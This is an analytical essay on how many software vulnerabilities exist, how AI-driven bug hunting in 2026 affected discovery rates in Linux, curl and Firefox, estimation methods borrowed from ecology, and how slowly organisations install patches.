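More than half of the pilot's 99 reports led to a fix, compared with 12% in Anthropic's programme. Better findings may explain the difference, but so may the proposed solutions included with the pilot's reports, or the money its six projects all receive from a GitHub security fund. The pilot averaged 16.5 reports per project, while Anthropic's programme averaged about 7.5 per project that received any. Neither average describes open-source software in general, because the organisers chose important projects and a shortage of reviewers limited how many reports they could send.

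Microsoft also tested how many known vulnerabilities its scanner misses. InfoQ reports that the scanner found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. Flaws that nobody has found yet may well be harder to detect, so the scanner could miss a much larger share of them.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand lines

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most connected devices, has about 40 million lines of code. Its vulnerabilities are counted in CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports, from a kernel maintainer's graph, that the number of CVEs per release stayed around 500 for several years, reached about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*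 (2026) gives a figure of nearly 2,000 for version 7.2 from the same graph.

Using the higher number, Linux has 2,000 vulnerabilities in 40 million lines, or 0.05 per thousand lines. Curl has 81 in about 185,000 lines, or 0.44 per thousand, which is almost nine times as many. Both calculations treat every line as equally relevant and every catalogued or confirmed vulnerability as one flaw. They also count only what people found during one release for Linux and more than ten months for curl.

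Most of the kernel's recent vulnerabilities are low priority or in obsolete drivers and features, and much of its code supports hardware that hardly anyone uses, so the difference in density doesn't mean that curl is nine times less secure. If only 4 million of the kernel's 40 million lines mattered to a typical computer, and those lines contained half of the flaws, their density would be 0.25, five times the original figure. The 4 million is invented, but the original figure needs some adjustment of this kind before anyone uses it to estimate an attacker's chances.

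Counting only serious flaws changes curl's result even more. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced one high-severity vulnerability in the October release. The project had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. One serious flaw in 185,000 lines is about 0.005 per thousand lines, roughly one-eightieth of the density of all curl's vulnerabilities.

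The Linux count roughly quadrupled within a few releases, mainly because AI tools found more of the existing vulnerabilities, some of which had probably been in the code for years. Curl's record supports the same explanation. It had fixed a total of 215 vulnerabilities by the release before October's. Although the code is nearly thirty years old, roughly a third of all its confirmed vulnerabilities were confirmed in 2026.

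Some kernel developers have responded by deleting code. Earlier in the year they removed a group of old drivers and the subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone-line standard, which together had contained dozens of known vulnerabilities. This is an easy way to reduce the number of flaws, but it does little to lower their density in the code people use.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

In one of Anthropic's best-known findings, Mythos Preview discovered a coding mistake in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The mistake would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the library's maintainers could patch it. A program with no coding mistakes can still be insecure if it relies on cryptography with a mathematical weakness.

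AI systems have also found flaws in the mathematics behind cryptography. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. One gets around older protections on signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

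A count of flaws per thousand lines of code would barely reflect a weakness in a widely used algorithm, because the weakness counts as one flaw even if a million programs use the algorithm. It is also slower to repair, because patching one program doesn't help the others, and the lasting solution is usually to replace the algorithm everywhere.

These discoveries are good evidence that mathematical weaknesses can remain after decades of expert attention. They are little help in estimating how common such weaknesses are, since the companies haven't published how many algorithms their models attacked without success. The 1024-bit keys were already outdated, so DeepMind's result is a little like a vulnerability in an old Linux driver. The weaknesses announced in December could matter more, but outsiders can't judge their practical value while the details remain secret.

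### How far a bug is from an exploit

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, by Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), distinguishes four things that people often call "bugs" in public discussion. A candidate report describes a suspected vulnerability. An accepted vulnerability is one that the maintainer has confirmed. An exploitable vulnerability also has a credible route for an attack, and an exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities and techniques to give an attacker access or control. A search can produce many candidate reports but few exploit chains.

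The paper gives formulas for the cost of each step. Let G be the cost of generating N candidates, V the cost of checking them, and s the share that are genuine vulnerabilities. Let I be the cost of finding out which of those are exploitable, and e the share that are. Then:

- cost per confirmed vulnerability = (G + V) / (N × s)
- cost per exploitable vulnerability = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model generates 1,000 candidates for $10,000, that an expert paid $100 an hour needs two hours to check each one, and that half are genuine. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs $420. Even if the model were free, each would cost $400, because nearly all the money goes to checking. At the 11% success rate of curl's November reports, the cost rises to about $1,900. If the expert then needs 20 hours to find out whether each of the 500 genuine vulnerabilities is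 exploitable, and one in ten is, each exploitable vulnerability costs $24,200, almost 58 times the original $420.

The example assumes that people do all the checking, but AI agents have begun to take it over. If they did all of it, most of the cost would disappear. MDASH tests whether its findings are exploitable in practice, and Mythos Preview built its own exploit for the wolfSSL flaw. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of multi-step attacks. Turning a bug into a working exploit was therefore already becoming easier in the spring of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

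Part of the gap between real systems and simulators remains because some defences don't depend on finding every bug. Firefox runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs a second vulnerability to get out and often more to defeat the operating system's protections. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published were sandbox escapes, which are useless until another bug has given the attacker control inside the sandbox. Mozilla had also redesigned Firefox to block a family of escapes that researchers had reported in earlier years. The logs of its AI search recorded many attempts to use that route, which the redesign stopped.

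Curl's serious vulnerability shows how hard it can be to turn a real flaw into a working attack. The program could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and in the worst case a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the victim's machine. But the victim had to be uploading a file of roughly the right size to that server, and the attack also depended on how the program's memory was arranged, which varies between systems. Stenberg thought an attempt would most likely just crash the program. Anthropic's scanner found the flaw, and the person who reported it supplied a working demonstration, so the attack was possible under controlled conditions.

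Market prices also suggest that usable exploits are scarce. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list from a company that buys exploits, with offers of up to $3 million for Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for the iPhone. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if an ordinary bug were enough. However, the prices predate the 2026 bug hunts, and they cover exclusivity and reliability as well as discovery.

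A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or one that attackers use before a fix exists. The same paper reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days used in real attacks in 2025. Mozilla alone fixed more than four times that many security bugs in one month. Some attacks go undetected, and attackers often have easier options, such as stolen passwords, so the small number doesn't prove that good exploits are hard to make. But attackers clearly never use most vulnerabilities.

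Heavily audited software still contains many vulnerabilities, and a better search can find hundreds that earlier ones missed. Serious vulnerabilities are much rarer in curl, and in a system with several layers of defence, even a serious one may be only the first part of an exploit. Nobody has published the share of the 2026 findings that a capable attacker could turn into a working attack. That share is probably small for software of this quality, but an attacker with thousands of bugs to choose from doesn't need a large one.

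## Whether fixing software flaws uses them up

Thousands of bugs help an attacker less if defenders fix them and few others remain. In 2014 Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it found or keep them for attacks. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the answer depended on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the total, and some fixes will remove vulnerabilities that foreign governments or criminals already know about. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so patching what the Americans find barely affects how easily anyone else can find another.

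Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so people searching separately often found the same ones. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. He favoured fixing almost everything, because a fix can remove the flaw an enemy was about to find, even if thousands remain that are harder to find.

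The security researcher Dan Geer was more optimistic, and proposed that the US government buy up the world's vulnerabilities and have them all fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes him as believing that they are "scarce enough" for this to work. If so, each purchase leaves fewer to find, and the government's spending eventually falls. Otherwise, high prices attract more searchers, who keep finding new flaws to sell, and the government has to keep paying indefinitely.

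### Evidence from old operating systems

If searchers are equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next, discoveries should slow as fewer flaws remain. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a public database of vulnerabilities. He found no visible decline in the discovery rate for Windows NT 4.0 or Solaris 2.5.1, which had more than 100 reported vulnerabilities each. The rates for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 sloped downwards, but the data were too noisy to rule out a constant rate. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

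This is weak evidence that flaws are dense. Rescorla claimed only that the data couldn't exclude a constant rate, and a few dozen irregular reports could easily hide a real decline. But he also showed why the answer matters. Announcing a flaw together with its fix tells attackers about it while many machines are still unpatched. Let C<sub>pub</sub> be the cost of the attacks that follow an announcement, C<sub>priv</sub> the cost of secret attacks by someone who finds the flaw first, and p the probability that an attacker will find it if the discoverer stays silent. Announcing the flaw then reduces the expected cost only if:

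p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If secret attacks cost $1 million and public ones cost $4 million, p would have to exceed 80%. In a very large pool of flaws, p is small for any one of them, so staying silent looks better.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied 7.5 years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 had been in the code from the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of them by the end. Finding them was slow, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

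Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so part of the decline may reflect less searching. They also had to count some bundles of fixes as one vulnerability each, which could make depletion look faster than it was. Still, OpenBSD is better evidence than Rescorla's four programs, because Ozment and Schechter traced each vulnerability through the source code to find when it first appeared.

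The code that was new or changed in each OpenBSD version had between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, with an average of 0.0066. Curl's maintainers confirmed about 67 times as many per thousand lines in 2026 alone, but searchers had far better tools by then. How vulnerabilities are defined can make an even larger difference. A reader's comment on the blog Errata Security cites a US Air Force scan of three million lines of proprietary code that reported one "software vulnerability" per eight lines, or 125 per thousand. That is about 19,000 times OpenBSD's average, and it probably includes many warnings that nobody had checked.

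Robert Graham's 2016 post, which appears above that comment, offers a way to reconcile the two camps. He argued that vulnerabilities are sparse in any one program, so searching a program like Chrome thoroughly can make it much more secure. But there is an enormous amount of code in the world, and programmers add new vulnerabilities faster than researchers remove old ones. Fixing a bug in an obscure internet-connected gadget therefore barely changes the total. An attacker who needs to get into one well-maintained system has few vulnerabilities to exploit, while one who will accept any victim has many.

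### Proofs that vulnerabilities never run out

Spring argues from the theory of computation that any modern software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. A procedure that could label each state any program reaches as secure or insecure would have to determine which states the program reaches, and therefore whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. Real computers have finite memory, but Spring points out that even a phone with 4 gigabytes has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

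The argument rules out a universal method for listing vulnerabilities, which is a weaker conclusion than Spring wants. A program that prints one word and stops may have no vulnerabilities, and someone can prove that without a method that works for every program. Spring accepts that specialised tools can prove particular security properties of particular systems. The theory therefore can't be used to work out how many flaws remain in Firefox, although it is a good reason not to expect a proof that none do.

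A newer paper, *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026), claims to settle the dispute with a formal proof. It presents a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that contains 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Each run writes a new module with five more, so there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities after k runs. Since k has no upper limit, the set of vulnerabilities is infinite.

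The result depends on what counts as a separate vulnerability. The paper defines a vulnerability by its software component, type of weakness and parameters, and treats two as distinct if the component or the parameters differ. Module 7 has a 23-byte buffer that an attacker can overflow and module 42 has a 58-byte one, so the paper counts the same copied mistake twice. Counting underlying mistakes instead would give at most 16, the original 11 plus the five in the template, however long the program ran.

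Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that the CVE catalogue also counts by component, giving identical bugs in two libraries separate entries. This is a fair defence of their arithmetic, but it makes the proof a result about how vulnerabilities are counted. They concede that people may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program. Patching can also be effective even if the total is infinite, since an attacker can only use the vulnerabilities that exist today. The factory example does show that a pool of vulnerabilities stays full if something keeps adding to it.

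### Counting frogs

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, and biologists have a similar problem counting frogs in a pond. In the 2015 column *The Undiscovered*, Geer described two of the biologists' methods and suggested that security researchers borrow them.

One method is to catch frogs, remove them, and repeat the hunt for the same length of time. In Geer's example the hunts catch 78 frogs and then 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, the second catch is smaller only because the first hunt removed some. The fraction caught is then 1 − 57/78, or about 27%, and the original number of frogs is:

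78² / (78 − 57) ≈ 290

The estimate is very sensitive to the second catch. A second catch of 70 would have given about 760, and with 78 or more the formula gives no usable estimate. For software, Geer suggested treating patches as the catch. If patches keep appearing at a constant rate, flaws may be too dense for fixing to deplete them.

OpenBSD's reports fit this method fairly well. With 58 old vulnerabilities found in the first period and 28 in the second, the method estimates an original pool of about 112, compared with about 129 from Ozment and Schechter's own model. Curl's reports don't fit, because better tools sharply raised the count in 2026, which breaks the assumption of equal effort in each period.

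The other method estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. If someone marks and releases 41 frogs, then later catches 62 and finds marks on six, about a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the 41 marked frogs should be about a tenth of all the frogs in the pond. The simple formula, 41 × 62 / 6, gives 424, and a correction for small samples lowers this to 377. With software, two people search the same program separately, and the flaws they both find correspond to the marked frogs in the second catch.

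This works only if a flaw found by one searcher is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and two tools can detect only the same 200. If each tool finds 100 of these at random, an average of 50 will appear on both lists. The estimate is then 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which misses the other 800 flaws. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some flaws are easier for everyone to find. It can also be too high. If one person searches only the network code and another only the graphics code, they will find no flaws in common, and the estimate will be infinite.

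Geer mentions a partial remedy from a 1993 study of design reviews, which is to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. But the method requires some flaws in each group to appear on more than one list, so it can't help with a group in which nobody finds any flaws. Spring adds that with fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

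*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether different AI models miss the same vulnerabilities. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that develops AI vulnerability scanners, and built the test from 95 vulnerabilities that its systems had already found. Ten inexpensive models each made four attempts at every vulnerability, with the relevant files supplied. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, the best one found 65 of the vulnerabilities and the ten together found 84. There were 21 that every model found and 11 that none did.

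All ten models found 21 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and all ten missed 11. This would be almost impossible if the models succeeded independently. With the same success rates, we would expect all ten to find about 0.2 of the vulnerabilities and all ten to miss about 0.03. Someone who assumed independence would therefore have concluded that the 84 vulnerabilities found by at least one model were the complete list. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of curl and much of the Linux kernel, while 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP.

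The models didn't all miss exactly the same vulnerabilities. One attempt by each of the four leading models found a combined 68 vulnerabilities on average, slightly more than four attempts by the best model alone. The test probably understates how much AI systems miss in general, because it contains only vulnerabilities that an AI system had found before. But none of the ten was a frontier model, and a stronger one might find some of the 11.

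### When two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw, is a real-world example of the overlap method. Older estimates of its rate were low. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*, a 2017 study by the think tank RAND found that outsiders discovered 5.7% of zero-days within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a rate of 12.7% for its whole dataset, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

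The second set of figures calls for some caution. The blog post *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017) objected that the researchers had counted merged records in Chrome's bug tracker as rediscoveries, although developers merge records for other reasons. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first version. The rates above come from the revised version.

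At RAND's rate, announcing a flaw is worthwhile under Rescorla's inequality only if secret attacks would do about 17 times as much damage as public ones, at least over a single year. But a low average can hide a high rate for the flaws that are easiest to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to measure how hard each vulnerability was to find, and concluded that finding and patching vulnerabilities makes attackers' searches harder.

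The Linux kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, according to the developer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison 2026). He said that most of the reports were correct and that duplicates, which had never occurred before, were arriving daily. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) also describes different groups reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, a second discovery led to the early publication of a flaw that developers were still keeping secret, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

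The duplicates could mean that few flaws are left, or that everyone's tools search the same places. Higher volume alone also explains part of the change, because any two reports can match, so duplicates rise faster than reports. About 10 reports a month make 45 pairs, while 225 make about 25,000. If every report were a random pick from a pool of 840 flaws, the list would go from one duplicate every year and a half to one a day.

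A pool of 840 seems too small, though, because the kernel's developers recorded more than 1,500 vulnerabilities for a single release in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the security list and the CVE catalogue don't cover the same bugs, but it suggests that searchers tend to find the same flaws. The Linux kernel's *security bugs* page also warns that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day", and tells people to treat them as public. If searchers found flaws at random, repeat discoveries would be spread more evenly over time, even though quick fixes leave little time for them. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blaming the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

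Firefox also shows that one generation of tools can give a misleading picture of how many flaws exist. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to fixes for only 22 security bugs, shortly before Mythos Preview found its 271. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but an estimate of Firefox's bugs based only on those Opus could find would probably have been far too low.

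The shared-tools explanation therefore looks more likely for the kernel, and it strengthens the case for patching. Even if thousands of flaws remain, fixing the ones that popular tools find removes those that an attacker with the same tools would find first. For such flaws p is now close to one, so by Rescorla's inequality, announcing them is better whenever secret attacks would do any appreciable damage. Patching them protects less against an attacker with a better, unreleased model, which may find flaws that nobody else's tools detect.

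### What faster discovery does to the pool

Mozilla thinks the search for flaws can eventually finish because "the defects are finite". It argues that people designed Firefox in modules so they could reason about its correctness, and that AI has found no bug there that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Encouragingly, this suggests the bugs are not too strange for people to find, but new flaws can still appear as fast as people fix the old ones.

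Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models such a pool together with the queue of known flaws waiting for repair. In a simplified version, U is the number of undiscovered flaws, η the number that programmers add each month, and λ the fraction of U that searchers find each month:

dU/dt = η − λU

The number of undiscovered flaws, U, is stable when programmers add flaws as fast as searchers find them, which happens at U = η/λ. If programmers add 100 flaws a month (η) and searchers find 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month (λ), both invented values, U is stable at 5,000. At that discovery rate, half of all new flaws would still be undiscovered after about 35 months, or 2.9 years, which is slightly above OpenBSD's minimum of 2.6 years.

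Now let AI raise λ to 0.10. Discoveries jump to 500 a month, then fall back towards 100 as the pool shrinks towards 1,000. After t months the number of discoveries per month is 100 + 400e<sup>−0.1t</sup>. If developers can fix 150 flaws a month, the backlog grows until discoveries drop below 150, which takes about 21 months:

| Month | Undiscovered flaws | Discoveries per month | Backlog | Total unfixed |
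|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 2,200 | 220 | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 21 | 1,490 | 149 | 2,460 | 3,950 |
| 48 | 1,030 | 103 | 1,570 | 2,600 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Developers fix 150 flaws a month and programmers add 100, so the total falls by only 50 a month until the backlog clears. Faster discovery moves flaws from the undiscovered pool to the backlog but doesn't repair them. If developers could fix only 100 a month, the total would stay at 5,000 and the backlog would approach 4,000. These known flaws could be the most dangerous, since attackers can run the same tools. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on curl's security reports. He wrote that "the backlog just grows" if the project doesn't handle reports about as fast as they arrive.

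Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, also suggested checking how old bugs are when people fix them to tell whether a project is running out of them. When few remain, nearly all the bugs being fixed should be recent. In the model, the median age at discovery eventually drops from 35 months to seven. The drop is gradual because a better tool first finds flaws from the old pool. The 15- and 20-year-old bugs that Mozilla found in Firefox are therefore compatible with Mozilla's optimism. Similar ages after several years of equally intense searching would count against that optimism.

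The model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but HoF-Bench shows they are not. In practice, discoveries could nearly stop while many hard-to-find flaws remain, then surge again when a better AI model can find some of them. A project might go through several such surges, and each would look like the final one as it faded.

AI may also add flaws by writing more code. If η doubles to 200 while λ stays at 0.10, the undiscovered pool settles at 2,000 and searchers keep finding 200 flaws a month. Developers who can fix 150 a month will fall behind by 50 a month indefinitely. If η rises to 500, the undiscovered pool returns to its original 5,000 and the benefit of faster discovery disappears. Mozilla warns that AI-assisted development could also make code too complex for people to understand, which might lower λ as well. However, AI can also lower η by checking code before release,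 and it can help write fixes. With 200 new flaws a month and the capacity to fix 250, the total number of unfixed flaws would again fall by 50 a month until the backlog cleared.

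## Unpatched systems: how long known flaws stay open

A fix in a project's code doesn't protect a computer until somebody installs it. *Patch latency* is the time from a flaw's discovery or publication to the installation of its fix. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a software library on March 1. The maintainers correct their code on March 15 and release a new version on April 1. A company whose accounting program contains the library ships its own update on May 1. One of its customers installs the update on most machines by June 1, but forgets a server in a branch office. By then, most of the customer's machines have been exposed to a known flaw for three months, and the server remains exposed. If the library is open source, anyone who read the March 15 correction could have worked out the flaw.

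### Fixes that never reach a release

Sometimes a fix never gets into a release. Developers usually work on a main copy of the code and keep separate copies, called branches, for versions already in use. They have to copy each security fix to every version they still support, which is called backporting. According to *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022), teams typically release the repaired old versions at regular intervals, so users may have to wait even after a fix has been backported.

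In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, a researcher at the company Orca Security who had looked for projects that failed to backport security fixes, or copy them from the main code into released versions. His scans returned thousands of cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw in the main code but not in the latest release. The public record of the change often cited the security advisory, so the maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a security problem. But backporting is largely manual, and small teams spend their time on features. Some had created a label to trigger automatic backports but never used it.

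Nisimi didn't say how many of the thousands he had confirmed, so his figure is more like Anthropic's count of candidates than a count of vulnerabilities. Even if most are false alarms, the real ones take an attacker unusually little work to find, because the maintainers have already found the flaws and published fixes. The attacker only has to notice that a release lacks one of those fixes.

Some scans instead overstate how many flaws are open. In an example from CyberDefenders' *Backporting*, Red Hat added a fix to PHP 5.3 in its version of Linux without changing the version number. A scanner that checks only that number will report the repaired machine as vulnerable.

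### How quickly organisations install fixes

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025, before the AI bug hunts of 2026. Its patching figures concern *known exploited vulnerabilities* (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers have used in real attacks and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists publicly. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. This median probably covers only completed fixes, since 74% of the flaws were not fully fixed.

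CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, among more than 13,000 organisations, the median one had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11 in 2024. Because these flaws are already known, an attacker only has to find out which organisations still have them.

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, each about one flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) presents them as a survival curve, which medical researchers use to show the share of patients still alive after a given time. Here the height of the curve is the share of flaws still open. Where the curve is steep, people are fixing flaws quickly, and where it is flat, they have nearly stopped. Unlike an average repair time, the curve includes flaws that nobody ever fixes.

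The table gives the share still open at five points on each year's curve. Each year begins in the previous November.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In 2025, organisations fixed about a fifth of the remaining flaws each week between days 7 and 28, but about 0.6% a week between days 280 and 364. If they had kept up the earlier pace, fewer than 5,000 of the 527 million recorded cases would have been open after a year, but about 47 million were. That figure may be slightly low because Qualys had less time to follow flaws that CISA listed late in the period.

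Organisations had closed 91% of the 2025 records by the end of the period. Verizon's figure is only 26%, apparently because it counts a flaw as fully fixed only if the organisation has removed it from every machine. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with 14 vulnerable machines would patch all of them only 27% of the time. The 26% is therefore more relevant to attacks on one particular organisation, and the 91% to attacks aimed at as many machines as possible.

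Verizon suggested that the data might be an early measurement of a "speed of light" for patching (quoted in Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), a limit on how fast any process can go when people must approve and schedule each change. The share still open after seven days offers some support, since it stayed between 60% and 71% for four years. But the share open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27% before rising again, so there was clearly room to improve after the first week. Speed also varies a lot by type of machine. Half of vulnerable laptops and desktops typically get the patch within 14 days, while the median for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment was 232 days.

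Verizon attributes the worse results of 2025 to the growing number of vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Qualys agrees. Its records of listed flaws rose by 78% in a year, but part of that rise comes from wider scanning. If the newly scanned machines were worse maintained than the rest, the results would have worsened even if nobody had become slower at patching.

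### When attackers arrive

Estimates of attackers' speed differ by months. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, gives an average of seven days *before* the patch for 2025, compared with one day before it in 2024. (Qualys quotes both figures.) Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days *after* a vulnerability's publication for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The two clocks start at different events, and they cover different flaws:

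| Source | Result | Clock starts at | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean of −7 days | Release of the patch | Exploited flaws in Google's analysis |
| Garrity | Median of 80 days | Publication of the CVE | 495 flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| Qualys | 26 of 52 exploited early | Public disclosure | Well-documented, mostly prominent exploited flaws |

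A mean can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is then minus seven days, but the median is plus five. Attackers have had similarly long head starts in practice, using a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before its disclosure and one in the core of Windows 182 days before. A few cases like these could pull Mandiant's mean well below zero.

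Garrity also found that the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. The median can still fall because it depends only on the flaws in the middle of the range, and attackers can exploit those sooner even if they exploit fewer flaws immediately.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives the timing of the first known attack for 495 flaws. Attackers had exploited 116 of them by publication, 75 more within 31 days, 156 later in the first year, and 148 (about 30%) only after more than a year. An organisation that installed every fix within 31 days of publication would have been ahead of the first known attack for 304 of the flaws (61%), provided a fix was available by then. This is quite encouraging for defenders, and it doesn't fit well with Qualys's view that organisations can no longer get ahead of attackers by patching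 faster.

Qualys bases that view partly on the 52 flaws it studied, 88% of which attackers exploited before the average organisation patched them. But it chose flaws with complete attack histories, and acknowledges that these may lean towards the famous ones. An organisation that patches after the first attack anywhere in the world may also never be attacked itself. VulnCheck's figures have the opposite weakness, because they measure the time until somebody notices an attack. If attackers use an old flaw quietly for a year, the data will count that year as time they took to exploit it. The true median is therefore probably shorter than 80 days.

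CISA generally lists a flaw after learning that attackers have used it, so the 68% still open after seven days were exposed to attacks that had already begun somewhere.

### The long tail

Qualys measures how much opportunity a flaw gives attackers in *exposure-days*, the number of affected machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable. Its main example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that let a specially made Word document run an attacker's code. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. Attackers were using the flaw 30 days before its disclosure in 2022, which gives 12,000 exposure-days. The 23 days after disclosure added about 6,200, and the months after that added about 14,600. After a year, about 15 of the 400 machines were still vulnerable.

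Faster patching could have removed much of the 14,600 exposure-days at the end, but none of the 12,000 before disclosure. Organisations also faced more kinds of attackers in those late days. Chinese-affiliated groups used Follina against chosen targets before it was public, and ransomware gangs adopted it later.

Log4Shell is the best-known example of a flaw that stays open for years. It affects Log4j, logging software that many Java programs use, and became public in December 2021. In 2026, Orca Security reported that 46.2% of the 1,079 organisations in its sample were still exposed to it (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*).

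Log4Shell could affect 46% of organisations and still be rare per machine. If each organisation had 620 machines and one machine in a thousand still had the flaw, about 46% of organisations would have at least one vulnerable machine. Attackers may also be unable to reach some of the affected programs. But organisations had more than four years to deal with one of the most publicised software flaws ever, so publicity alone seems unlikely to get the remaining machines patched.

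Some devices will never get a patch because their manufacturer has stopped making them. This is a particular problem with *edge devices*, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Garrity found that newly exploited flaws continue to appear in most manufacturers' edge devices. In the first half of 2026, CISA issued a directive on the risk from unsupported edge devices. Without a patch, the owner has to replace the device, isolate it or accept the risk.

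Flaws become less attractive to attackers as they age, on average. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) summarises an analysis of how often attackers return to a listed flaw. The chance of a return roughly halves by 30 days, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. So each of the 47 million year-old openings is probably less dangerous than an opening in its first week. However, 148 of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year, so an organisation can't safely ignore old flaws that attackers haven't used yet.

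### Why most open flaws do little harm

Qualys counted 48,172 new vulnerabilities in 2025 and found that attackers had turned 357 of them (0.74%) into working remote attacks. By February 2026, CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities contained 1,517 of the 315,354 ever published (0.48%). VulnCheck keeps a broader list. The flaws it added in the first half of 2026 equaled 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

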